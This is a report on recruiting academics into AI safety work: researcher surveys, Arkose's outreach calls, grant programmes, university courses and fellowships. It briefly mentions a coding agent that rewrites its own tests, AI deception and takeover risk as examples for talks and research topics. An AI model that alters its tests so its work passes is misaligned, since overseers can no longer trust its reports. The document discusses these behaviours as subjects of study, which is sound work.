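Later in 2022, for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and a colleague, Burns, had about 28 machine learning researchers read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Each participant spent about three and a half hours going through all eight, and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

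The researchers preferred *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by the language model researcher Sam Bowman, written for others in his field, came next. An article by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. Gates and Burns thought these last two were excellent and knew that effective altruists liked them, so advocates who choose readings by their own taste could easily choose badly.

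In their comments, participants often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. Many disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction. Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, has described the different ways of thinking behind this. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which could get worse, while philosophers are willing to use thought experiments about very advanced systems that do things no current system can. Machine learning researchers use the engineers' kind of reasoning every day, have good ways of checking it, and have probably seen a lot of confident speculation about AI turn out to be wrong.

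But technical content explains only part of the ranking. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment research came sixth of eight, even though he was one of the best-qualified technical speakers on the list. Gates's talk, which was mainly about what other researchers thought, came second. The audience may have cared as much about whether a talk covered their colleagues or their own work as about whether it was technical.

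The test has several weaknesses. Everyone went through the material in the same order, so a reaction to one text could affect the rating of the next. The authors' names were visible, and one of the people running the test had made the second-placed talk. First and second place averaged 5.7 and 5.4 out of 7, a difference small enough to be luck. The gap between the top and bottom is more believable.

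It is also unclear whether the favourites were persuasive. Gates and Burns measured whether people liked and agreed with each text, not whether it changed their minds. One reader pointed out that the two least popular pieces might also be the most direct about existential risk. Researchers can easily agree with a text that makes modest claims, and high agreement may only show that they already held its views.

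Another reader objected that the exercise seemed to assume the arguments were right and only the presentation needed work. If knowledgeable researchers remain unconvinced, advocates should want to know whether those researchers have found a mistake. Gates replied that the interviews had explored these disagreements, and added that a researcher with selfish priorities might rationally keep working on AI even if the risk was high. The second point may explain why someone who accepts the argument doesn't act on it, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the argument is wrong.

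### Conversations with academics in Germany

Marius Hobbhahn talked about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, many of them at the University of Tübingen, while studying for a master's degree and then a doctorate. Hobbhahn's count in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* includes everything from short chats to invited talks. Some of the conversations took place at gatherings of doctoral students, beside a poster titled "AI safety introduction—questions welcome" that took about an hour to make.

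Bachelor's and master's students were the most receptive, but they were years away from doing research and sometimes lacked the background to follow the details. Doctoral students could follow the details and were mostly interested. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, but Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors and some of them were intrigued, so this is weak evidence at most. Senior academics owe their standing to their current subject and have seen several rounds of AI hype. They may also have been less inclined to take advice from a doctoral student.

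Most people disliked alarm. When Hobbhahn motivated the subject with extinction, listeners were less likely to take it seriously, and some suspected him of using an enormous possible loss to make up for a weak argument. Hobbhahn found that reaction understandable. He had felt the same about claims that nuclear power plants will end civilisation, because nobody had explained how they would. Tim van Erven had the same complaint about the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, another critic of that survey, told Scientific American that he would rather see "a careful risk analysis" than questions about how much to worry. A step-by-step account of how an AI system could get out of control would answer all three objections better than a more alarming warning.

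Technical openings worked better. Hobbhahn might point out that nobody can see how a neural network reaches its answers, then ask what could go wrong if a much more powerful system were equally opaque. Academics also took papers more seriously than blog posts, even before peer review. They wanted a next step close to their own work. For instance, someone who trained systems by reward could study how to design better rewards, and someone who worked on neural networks could study what happens inside them.

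Even so, people who agreed that the problem was very serious and knew how to help rarely changed what they did. A doctoral student needs publications to get a postdoc, and in 2022 many academics regarded AI safety as too abstract or not quite serious, so switching subjects because of one conversation would have been rash. Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some people work on AI safety, which made it easier to take criticism and less disappointing when a listener wasn't persuaded. Hobbhahn knows of people who entered the field because of these conversations, but doesn't say how many.

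### Should an advocate open with extinction?

Gates, Burns and Hobbhahn all lean towards starting with a technical problem. The evidence is consistent but narrow, since all of it comes from 2022 and from small or informal samples of machine learning researchers. An academic who had talked to 30 to 50 faculty members over six years commented on Hobbhahn's essay that conservative academics had been quite responsive to arguments about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the Harvard talk, which led with extinction, raised many newcomers' estimates of the risk but no expert's.

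A gentle opening can also lead researchers to relabel their work as safety research. Hobbhahn noticed that many academics preferred to reframe their existing topic so that it sounded like AI safety, without changing it much, and admitted to having done the same. A researcher who has spent years making image classifiers more reliable can put "safety" in the next grant application and carry on as before. The advocate then mistakes the new label for a change in the research.

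Researchers are easier to persuade when AI safety is defined broadly. When AI Impacts asked whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, 70% of respondents said yes, but its examples of such research included making models easier to interpret and, for some respondents, reducing bias. Much of that work was already under way for other reasons. The student group at British Columbia also defines safety broadly, which makes it similarly hard to judge what the group has achieved.

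Some of this work is relevant to extinction. Hobbhahn found existing academic research on reliability and interpretability useful, and sometimes exactly what was needed. But a researcher who has never heard the full claim about extinction can't tell which parts of the work matter most for it. A method that explains a small image classifier may be easier to publish than one that could reveal deception in a very capable system, and a researcher who thinks the aim is "interpretability" has good reason to choose the easier paper.

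Honesty is another reason to state the full claim to researchers, as it is with students. A researcher who later learns that the advocate privately expected a disaster may discount everything else the advocate said, including the parts that were right. Understating the claim also hurts other people who share the concern. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about, and that becomes harder if even people who fear extinction avoid the word.

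Recent news has strengthened the case for mentioning extinction openly. Hobbhahn's advice assumed that the listener was spending the "first five minutes in their lives" on the subject. Few AI researchers can still be that new to it after the autumn of 2026, when Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". A speaker who avoids the topic now may seem evasive. But blunt statements still have a drawback. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's for a blunder or for marketing.

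The *Pacing the Frontier* statement suggests a middle way. It never mentions extinction, but it describes in plain technical terms how people could lose control of AI. More than a thousand people who build these systems signed it. The milder wording may not be why they signed, since the danger also looked much closer by 2026.

The advice not to open with extinction is sound only if the speaker raises it later. Hobbhahn usually avoided the subject unless someone asked, which risks leaving it out altogether. A speaker visiting a machine learning group could start with a coding agent that rewrites its own tests and ask what a far more capable system might do if it behaved the same way. The speaker could then say plainly that some researchers think the result could be human extinction, explain why others disagree, and ask anyone who wants to help what they would change about their next project.

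## Can professors be recruited, and what do they add?

Some professors can be recruited, though grants and publishable problems seem to attract them more reliably than conversations do. Arkose made the most systematic attempt at direct contact, holding calls with 311 experienced machine learning researchers and engineers before it closed in 2025. By comparison, a single British funding round for alignment research received more than 800 applications. A professor who gets involved can teach a course for credit and supervise doctoral students, which a student group cannot do.

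### Arkose's calls

Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers in 2022 and then founded Arkose, which offered similar conversations as a regular service. Each week its staff emailed 200 to 500 machine learning professionals to invite them to book a call. The overall response rate was 2.3%, so a week's emails would have brought in roughly 5 to 12 replies.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 people. It found 179 of them by emailing researchers who had published at one of the field's three main conferences. Arkose spoke to only about two of these researchers a week, so either many replies never led to a call or it sent fewer emails for part of the period. The other people came mainly through referrals and its website, and tended to know more about AI safety already.

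Arkose's calls lasted 37 minutes on average. In them, Arkose introduced existential and catastrophic risks from AI, explained how safety research related to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, grants or training that might suit them. It could also introduce people to one of 41 experts, and 114 people set goals that Arkose would check on later. But 96% of people had only one call, and student organisers at Georgia Tech think a career change usually takes frequent contact.

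Arkose reached people who were new to AI safety, whereas most other outreach attracts people who are already curious. By its own assessment, 46% of those it found by email had no prior knowledge of the subject, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments.

Arkose's best-known result is that 78% of participants who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of participants, about 162 people, gave feedback, so the 78% represents about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. If everyone who gave no feedback had also benefited, the true figure would be 88%. It is probably nearer 41%, since someone who thought the call was a waste of time has little reason to fill in a form about it.

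The acceleration was also mostly small. In Arkose's published breakdown of the first 86 responses, 61.6% of people reported an acceleration of up to three months, which could mean simply reading a paper in March instead of June. Another 13.9% reported three to twelve months, and 3.5% (three people) reported a significant change of trajectory.

These answers are hard to interpret because people gave them straight after the call. To say how much sooner the call would get them involved, they had to guess what they would have done without it, and someone who had known nothing about AI safety an hour earlier could hardly know that.

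Arkose also sent people a form six months later, which is a better test. After 223 calls, it had 12 replies, though many participants had not yet reached the six-month mark. Five of the 12 had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These answers are encouraging, but people who had taken action were probably more likely to reply. Arkose later shared a chart of the six-month results, but kept individual successes private to protect people's data.

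None of these figures separates professors from doctoral students, postdocs and engineers, so they are better evidence about experienced researchers in general than about professors.

### Why Arkose closed

Arkose ran out of money. In applying for more, it estimated that a year at its existing size would cost $300,000, or about $1,000 per call. Its earlier calls probably cost more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, had given it $683,000 in mid-2023, and Arkose expected that money to last until around the date when it ended up closing. If it spent the whole grant, the cost was about $2,200 per call and $5,400 per person who reported an acceleration. These figures include setting up the organisation and running a website of papers, jobs and grants. The spending would be a bargain if even five of those people became alignment researchers, but poor value if they only read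 a few papers sooner.

In May 2025, Arkose appealed for $200,000 to keep running for another year. It had applied to every major funder of AI safety field-building and several minor ones, and said several had told it that it was close to meeting their standard. The funders gave it little or no feedback, so outsiders can't tell whether they doubted the results, the method or the need for more researchers. Arkose guessed that they feared poor outreach would put senior researchers off.

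The application listed several ways the project could fail, including running out of people to contact. Victoria Brook had taken over the calls from Gates in mid-2024, and the response rate to cold emails had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7%. Arkose had contacted the most promising people first, so later emails went to people it was less sure about. Brook also worked on British time, so Americans had to book calls in the morning.

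Brook's calls seem to have gone about as well as Gates's earlier ones. Among participants who gave feedback, 76% of Brook's and 79% of Gates's reported an acceleration. This is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on one person's talent for conversation.

Another worry was that the task might be too hard, because changing research direction in mid-career is a lot to ask of someone after one conversation. The last worry was that AI safety might not be short of researchers. Kairos has since come to think that generalists are scarcer than researchers.

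Arkose's closure is only weak evidence that the calls didn't work. Arkose offered to show interested donors summaries of calls with particularly high or low impact, so some funders may have known more than the public does when they turned it down. They may also have thought Arkose was good but had something better to fund. A year later, Kairos had $50 million, 250 times what Arkose had asked for.

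### What a professor needs

Brook found that career advice often didn't suit academics, who usually have stable jobs. With professors, Arkose stressed that AI safety is a serious field whose papers get into top conferences and whose projects get funding. Brook looked for overlap with a professor's existing research, then mentioned any open grants.

In a university laboratory, a professor uses grants to pay doctoral students, who do most of the experiments and need published papers to get their next job. A professor who moves the laboratory to an unfamiliar subject puts the students' careers at risk too. The move is safer with a grant, or with a problem that conference reviewers already recognise. Experiments on large AI models also need computing power that many departments can't afford.

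The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the development of dangerous AI, invites professors who want funding for graduate students or postdocs to apply to its *AI Existential Safety Community*. The community's page lists 64 faculty members, including Stuart Russell, but this is only a rough guide to how many are active because the list is partly out of date. For example, it still places David Krueger at Cambridge, though he has moved to Montreal.

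The Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship covers five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 recipients, eight from 2022 and two from 2025. For the postdoctoral version, a mentor, typically a professor, must promise in writing to support the applicant's research on existential safety, according to Harvard's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. This gives applicants a reason to recruit professors.

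The fellowships have unusually strict terms. Applicants who work on preventing self-driving car crashes or making sentencing software less racist would have to show how that work fits into a plan to reduce existential risk, since it doesn't automatically count as existential safety research. This should discourage researchers from relabeling what they already do. Fellows must also agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic within two years of finishing. That protects the fellowship's independence but probably puts off some good applicants.

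Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, makes much larger grants to research teams. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that academics are "underleveraged". AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have less commercial reason to pay for basic safety science than for better products. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million, over one to three years. A separate call, which UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) passed on to its researchers, offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for research on how AI models work internally. University at Albany's *Scaling AI Safety in Multi-Agent World* advertised a third call, run with Google DeepMind and others, on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

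The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has worked with academics through joint projects and grants. UK AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes joint projects that usually last four to six months, including one with Sergey Levine at Berkeley on reducing deception in AI models. The institute's Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, though much of the money was for work on misuse and security.

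The institute's largest programme for academics is the Alignment Project, an international fund whose backers include governments, charities and AI companies. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get cloud computing and advice from the institute's alignment team. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available in total. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. Others went to academics outside computing, such as economists.

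| | Pays for | Amount | Applications in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, doctoral fellowship | One student for five years | Tuition, plus $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research | Paused |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | A research project | Up to $5 million | Closed in May |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | A research project | £50,000 to £1 million | Closed |

An advocate who persuades a professor in December 2026 can't send them to any of these three. The Future of Life Institute is reassessing its fellowships and has given no date for their return. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project's first grants in February 2026 and promised a second round. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely that year, though AISI expected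 to run other academic grants. A professor who plans a laboratory around five-year doctorates may reasonably hesitate to rely on such irregular funding.

The 800 applications are still the best sign that academics will work on alignment if someone pays them. Arkose's emails led to 179 calls in a year and a half, and an application takes far more effort than a call. But the applicants must have included people who already worked on alignment, and some who would have described their research differently to a different funder. The institute turned down more than nine in ten applications, so a lack of money probably limits this work more than a lack of interest does for now.

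### What professors added at Georgia Tech

In 2025-26, organisers of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group, had one-to-one conversations with about eight professors they hadn't worked with before. These led to several new research projects, including a collaboration with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and work on how AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, reaches its answers. The group also got its own free conference room for its courses and for members to work in.

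At least six faculty members said they would contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of the College of Computing approved the idea. The dean's approval is more impressive, because a verbal promise is easy for a professor to make. Neither guarantees that the centre will open. If it does, it could provide some of the supervisors the group's students lack, and it would remain after the student leaders graduate.

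At the leaders' usual rate, eight one-to-one conversations take about two weeks. Few other uses of an organiser's time seem to have brought in so much. But Georgia Tech's group had existed for four years and already had faculty advisers, so professors would probably be less receptive to a new club. The organisers also don't report how many professors ignored them or declined.

Professors may not share the group's main concern. AlphaFold is a safe subject for a biologist or computer scientist who has never thought about extinction, and understanding how it works could lead to methods that help with more dangerous systems, as well as several good papers on proteins. Georgia Tech describes the group's aim as steering AI research and policy "for society's benefit", which almost any professor could support.

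### Courses for credit

A faculty member can also teach AI safety as part of a degree. Students earn credit for the work, so they have more reason to finish it than they would in a club's reading course. A degree course also has the university's approval, and its teacher can set assignments that take weeks.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, first taught the graduate course CS 2881R in autumn 2025. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching assistant, 274 people filled in an interest form. To be considered, they had to reproduce a published experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways. The official evaluation lists 65 students, about a quarter of those who had shown interest.

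Students then reproduced a second safety paper and tried changing something about it. For the final project, they wrote a five-to-ten-page paper and presented a poster. Barak reimbursed up to about $500 per project. Researchers from AI companies and universities gave many of the lectures.

The course evaluation (Harvard, 2025) received 44 responses, though students could skip questions. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department average of 3.99. Thirty students answered a question about whether the course had pointed them to a possible dissertation topic or laboratory, and 23 of them gave it the top mark. This result is more useful than the overall rating for anyone hoping to find future researchers.

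One student wrote that the course had strengthened their desire to work in AI safety, while another had enjoyed it but didn't want to change research interests. A third had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI". Barak was teaching a subject and had no duty to worry his students, but an advocate who counts such courses as outreach should expect some of these courses to leave students calmer.

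In the sharpest complaint in the evaluation, a student said the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student also wanted more time to challenge guest speakers and thought that posting almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Readers of the teaching assistant's account raised a related worry about Barak's connection to OpenAI. One feared that such courses would ignore the danger of self-improving AI, which OpenAI has said it wants to develop safely. Another trusted Barak to handle the conflict of interest fairly but worried that people very concerned about AI risk rarely get to teach, because computer science departments seldom hire them.

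The course has since given self-improvement more attention. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) lists two lectures on it for autumn 2026, and sessions on cyberattacks, regulation and whether AI systems have welfare. It also lists a question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. This is a rare opportunity for students, but it won't ease any concern that the course is too close to the company.

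Stanford's CS120, *Introduction to AI Safety*, covers a wider range of harms. Max Lamparth taught it in autumn 2025, with weekly quizzes and a final project worth a third of the grade. The timetable (Stanford, 2025) includes biased data, mental health, attacks on AI models and the supervision of systems more capable than people. One lecture was titled "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype", and attendance was optional for the lecture on what intelligence is and whether intelligent systems want anything. According to the course page, white men in rich countries have written much of the recent work on existential risk. A student who did well in CS120 would know what the argument over AI and human extinction is about, but could remain unconvinced that AI might cause it.

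Yu-Xiang Wang taught a course on the safety of generative AI at the University of California, San Diego, that same autumn. The AI company Thinking Machines gave students access to its tool for training models, according to UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025), which also states that sponsorship does not influence content or grading. Neither Stanford nor San Diego seems to have published enrolment figures.

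More universities may soon offer such courses. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited faculty and graduate students who want to copy the Harvard course to get in touch, and said they might help with administrative costs. But money alone won't be enough. A professor who agrees to teach AI safety may still need a committed student to do much of the work. The Harvard course's teaching assistant spent a great deal of time on it, and one student thought this assistant had devised the assignments while the other staff were "rather tuned-out".

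### Is academia too slow?

People who expect very powerful AI within a few years may object that all this is too slow. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who starts in 2027 will finish in about 2032. Paul Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover before the end of 2029. Even the Alignment Project, which moved quickly for a government programme, took seven months from launch to first awards. If Christiano is right, training new professors is hardly worthwhile, and advocates would do better to recruit people who can contribute within months.

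This objection is partly wrong. Doctoral students can change topic mid-degree, especially if their supervisor agrees. Arkose focused on experienced researchers because it expected them to contribute to the literature quickly. Teaching can also keep up with the field. One Harvard student reported that Barak sometimes assigned papers from the same week.

The pressure to publish is a more serious problem. Academics get jobs and promotions for new results, whether or not those results make advanced AI safer. The Harvard teaching assistant thinks academia could be especially useful for checking other people's results, because many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked" and somebody needs to find out when it stops working. Conferences tend to prefer new work, so academics who do this checking may get little credit for it. The Harvard course partly solved the problem by giving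 students grades for reproducing published results.

Professors train new researchers, decide who gets a doctorate, and write the references that get people jobs. A nonprofit can teach someone to do alignment research but can't award them a degree. Zhijing Jin, for example, received the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship in 2022 and is now, about four years later, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where she can train others in her own laboratory. The institute also lists her among the faculty whom new applicants could ask to mentor them. She might well have become a professor without the fellowship, and some of her laboratory's papers, such as one on how countries moderate online content, have little obvious connection to extinction.

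Professors can also be more independent than company researchers, since a tenured professor can criticise an AI company and keep their job. But AI companies have ties to academic work too. An OpenAI employee teaches the Harvard course, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind helps to pay for one of the Schmidt Sciences calls. An academic who relies on such money may be nearly as reluctant to criticise these companies as their own employees are.

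How much an advocate should invest in professors depends largely on how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it by 2029 should mostly ask professors to change their current students' projects, check AI companies' safety claims and speak in public. Someone who thinks it may be 15 years away has a much stronger case for funding doctorates and new courses. Since nobody knows when it will arrive, it seems sensible to start with help that is useful either way, such as a grant that lets a professor's existing students work on alignment now.

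## Why recruit academics from outside computing?

Many questions about AI existential risk involve treaties, courts, economies and values, which academics in other fields have studied for much longer than AI researchers have. These academics can also host a public debate and press the speaker on weak points. Most can't check technical claims themselves, but philosophers paid by an AI safety nonprofit to study the subject have written some of the more careful criticism of the argument that AI poses an existential risk.

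### A question for each discipline

Nate Soares wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but few would stop unless they could tell whether their rivals had stopped too. Political scientists study how countries monitor each other's promises. Julia Morse wrote a book about the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Julia C. Morse*, the book examines how the body puts pressure on countries that don't comply by publishing a list of them. Much of the pressure comes from banks, which become wary of listed countries. Could a similar list make investors and chip makers avoid a country that trained a forbidden AI system? A country can get off a financial blacklist by reforming its laws, but one secret training run might cause a disaster, so an AI agreement would also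 need a way to catch cheats early.

Lawyers can ask who should pay when an AI system does harm. Ordinary damages won't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave nobody alive to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, worked on this problem in 2023 as a fellow of PIBBSS, an organisation that brings academics from other fields into AI safety. Weil proposed strict liability, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and extra damages after smaller accidents to reflect the larger disaster the company had risked.

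Suppose a company's AI system causes $10 million of harm in circumstances that also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million, so a court might order the company to pay $110 million in total. This would be difficult because the court would have to get the 1-in-10,000 estimate from experts who disagree enormously. The scheme also works only if small accidents happen before the large one.

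For economists, an obvious question is whether growth would speed up or run into limits if AI did most work, including research. A simple model of innovation is

growth rate of technology = R ÷ A^β,

where R is research effort, A is how advanced technology already is, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, and R therefore rises in step with A, the growth rate becomes A^(1−β). Growth then accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if β is above 1. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly are in effect betting on a low β. Economists can also ask what happens to ordinary people's political influence once governments no longer depend on their labour, which matters for the possibility that humanity survives but loses its say over the future.

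Philosophers have long argued about what people should value, and the question becomes practical when an AI system serves millions of people and must follow some people's wishes over others'. Many AI researchers start from people's preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences are a poor guide to what people have reason to value, and argue that an AI assistant should meet standards suited to its role. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose that AI follow principles from a fair process, so that people who disagree about values could still accept them.

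Physicists and biologists have experience assessing dangers with little or no precedent. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it. There is no comparable natural record of systems more capable than any person, which is one reason estimates of the risk from AI vary so much. Biologists may be more helpful on groups of AI agents. Matthew Lutz, who had studied how army ants behave collectively, ran experiments on what groups of language models might do that a single, more powerful model could not.

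### Oxford's programme for social scientists

Political scientists are "largely absent" from policy discussions of AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* (2026). The initiative, an Oxford research group where Morse is a visiting fellow, wanted to train 15 to 20 social scientists. It announced the training programme on 27 April 2026 and gave applicants less than two weeks to apply.

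Each part of the programme removes an obstacle that keeps academics in their old subject. Someone who has spent ten years on arms control may avoid AI because learning how it works would take months and asking basic questions in front of experts is embarrassing. The Oxford programme requires no prior knowledge, so nobody needs to pretend to have it. Its training is online once a month, which can fit around a full teaching load. A full-time fellowship is harder to fit in. One doctoral student who commented on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* was very interested but didn't know whether they could take seven months off their degree.

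Fellows also develop research proposals in small groups, so an academic whose department has nobody else working on AI has people to criticise drafts and share the work. The conference in Oxford, planned for 8 to 10 October with travel and accommodation paid, was meant to provide more training, feedback on the proposals and introductions to AI experts. A political scientist who knows an AI expert can later ask them whether a paper's technical assumptions make sense.

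The last obstacles are money and time. After the conference, fellows could apply for seed grants and course buyouts. A seed grant pays for early work, such as a pilot survey, that can help win a larger grant. A course buyout pays someone else to teach one of a fellow's courses, which frees time for research. Both are competitive, so some fellows will probably return to a full teaching load with a good proposal and no money to carry it out. The programme also can't do much about promotion committees that prefer articles on established subjects.

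Nobody seems to have published the results of the October conference or the names of any grant winners. Two months is also too short to produce new research, so for now outsiders can judge only the programme's design.

The call for applications doesn't mention extinction. Its suggested topics include international monitoring, competition over technology, and AI's relationship to authoritarian politics. A fellow could therefore study how dictators use AI for surveillance, which may have little to do with AI existential risk. Applicants had to describe their experience of public-facing scholarship, so Oxford presumably hopes they will talk to policymakers and journalists as well as colleagues.

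### Three older programmes

Other organisations have been recruiting outside computing for longer, and they differ mainly in whom they recruit.

| | Philosophy fellowship | PIBBSS fellowship | Stanford summer fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Center for AI Safety | PIBBSS | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative |
| When | 2023 | Since 2022 | Since 2020 |
| Participants | Academic philosophers | Mostly doctoral students and postdocs from many fields | Stanford students |
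| Length | Seven months | About three months | Ten weeks in 2026 |
| Size | About 12 | 20 in 2022, 18 in 2023 | 10 to 20 projects planned in 2020 |
| Pay | $60,000 | $3,000 to $4,000 a month | $8,000 in 2026 |

The philosophy fellowship was the most generous. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) also offered to cover student fees and help with housing. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists guest speakers from both philosophy and AI, including the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan and the DeepMind research scientist Rohin Shah.

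By the end of 2023 the fellows had written 21 papers, some still drafts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). They had also started three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books and a special issue of a journal. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) lists a grant of $1,433,000 from Open Philanthropy, which works out to about $68,000 per paper. The grant also covered a technical workshop and competition prizes, so the cost per paper was probably somewhat lower.

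The special issue of *Philosophical Studies* received more than 30 submissions. Digitale Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library's catalogue, lists the 22 published papers, at least seven of which have a former fellow as first author. Submissions were due by 1 November 2023, and the issue came out in 2025. That is normal for philosophy but slow for a subject that changes every few months.

The Center doesn't seem to have published a list of what all the fellows did next. Some stayed in philosophy, including Cameron Kirk-Giannini, an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark who co-edited the special issue. This was consistent with the Center's aim of getting more philosophers to work on AI safety within their own profession. In 2023 the Center also tried a much shorter format for lawyers, inviting 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers to a three-day workshop. Some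 of the attendees then founded a consortium of legal academics interested in AI safety.

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship pairs researchers who study complex systems, such as brains or ecosystems, with mentors from alignment. The 2022 fellows included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists and two economists. They spent six weeks reading about AI risk before starting their projects.

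The organisers thought that 6 to 10 of these 20 fellows had made interesting research progress, and that the programme had had a significant counterfactual effect on 12. They justified the second figure by saying that many fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. That makes an effect plausible, but the organisers had no comparison group, and some of those fellows might have found the subject another way. The organisers also acknowledged that PIBBSS had attracted few legal and political theorists, the kind of people Oxford later set out to recruit, and that the fellows had produced less finished work than hoped.

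The organisers partly blamed academic incentives, because fellows tended to aim for papers instead of quicker forum posts. Paul Edwards, who studies science and technology at Stanford, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the forums exclude academics. Both complaints have merit. A forum post can get useful comments within a day, but an anthropologist or economist is more likely to read and trust an article in a journal they know.

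PIBBSS chose more experienced people in 2023, with about three more years of research behind them on average. PIBBSS's organisers said that fellows from that year went on to publish on AI risk, teach university courses about it or join AI safety organisations. A later fundraising page from PIBBSS names several academics it had helped bring into the field:

- Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded Simplex, a research organisation. Shai and colleagues trained a small language model on data from a simple process with hidden states, and found inside the model a geometric map of what an ideal observer would believe about those states.
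- Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician, hoped to supervise graduate students and postdocs on AI safety problems.
- Fernando Rosas, an expert on complex systems with more than 125 published articles, joined PIBBSS as a research affiliate. Rosas had previously had "no idea" how to start doing the kind of AI research he wanted to do.

These are success stories from an organisation that was asking for money, so they show what is possible, not what usually happens. By 2026 the fellowship had more than 73 alumni (PIBBSS, 2026), but the organisation doesn't report how many were still working on AI safety. Now renamed Principles of Intelligence, it advertised a summer fellowship in London that year. Its first winter fellowship, for about 20 researchers, was due to start in Cape Town in November. Open Philanthropy awarded the organisation almost $1.7 million in April 2025, according to Good Ventures'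 *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025).

### A Stanford course on human extinction

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative grew out of a course for first-year students. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who specialises in infectious disease, wrote to Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask if he would like to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had spent 30 years working on climate change, immediately said yes. They first taught the course in spring 2019, covering pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. About 100 students took it the following year, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

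Luby and Edwards launched the initiative in May 2020 with summer stipends of $7,500 for undergraduates, who had to find a mentor and write a proposal. Applicants most wanted to work on climate change. The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* reports that the course also led to a new "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions" track in an existing degree around the same time. Open Philanthropy later gave the initiative $1.5 million over two years for student education.

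The Stanford initiative may have done most for AI safety through MATS, a research mentoring programme that some Georgia Tech students later joined. MATS began as a two-month collaboration with the initiative, supported by early Open Philanthropy grants totalling $195,000. The epidemiologist and the historian of technology behind the initiative couldn't have supervised the MATS research themselves, but the initiative connected the programme to a respected university.

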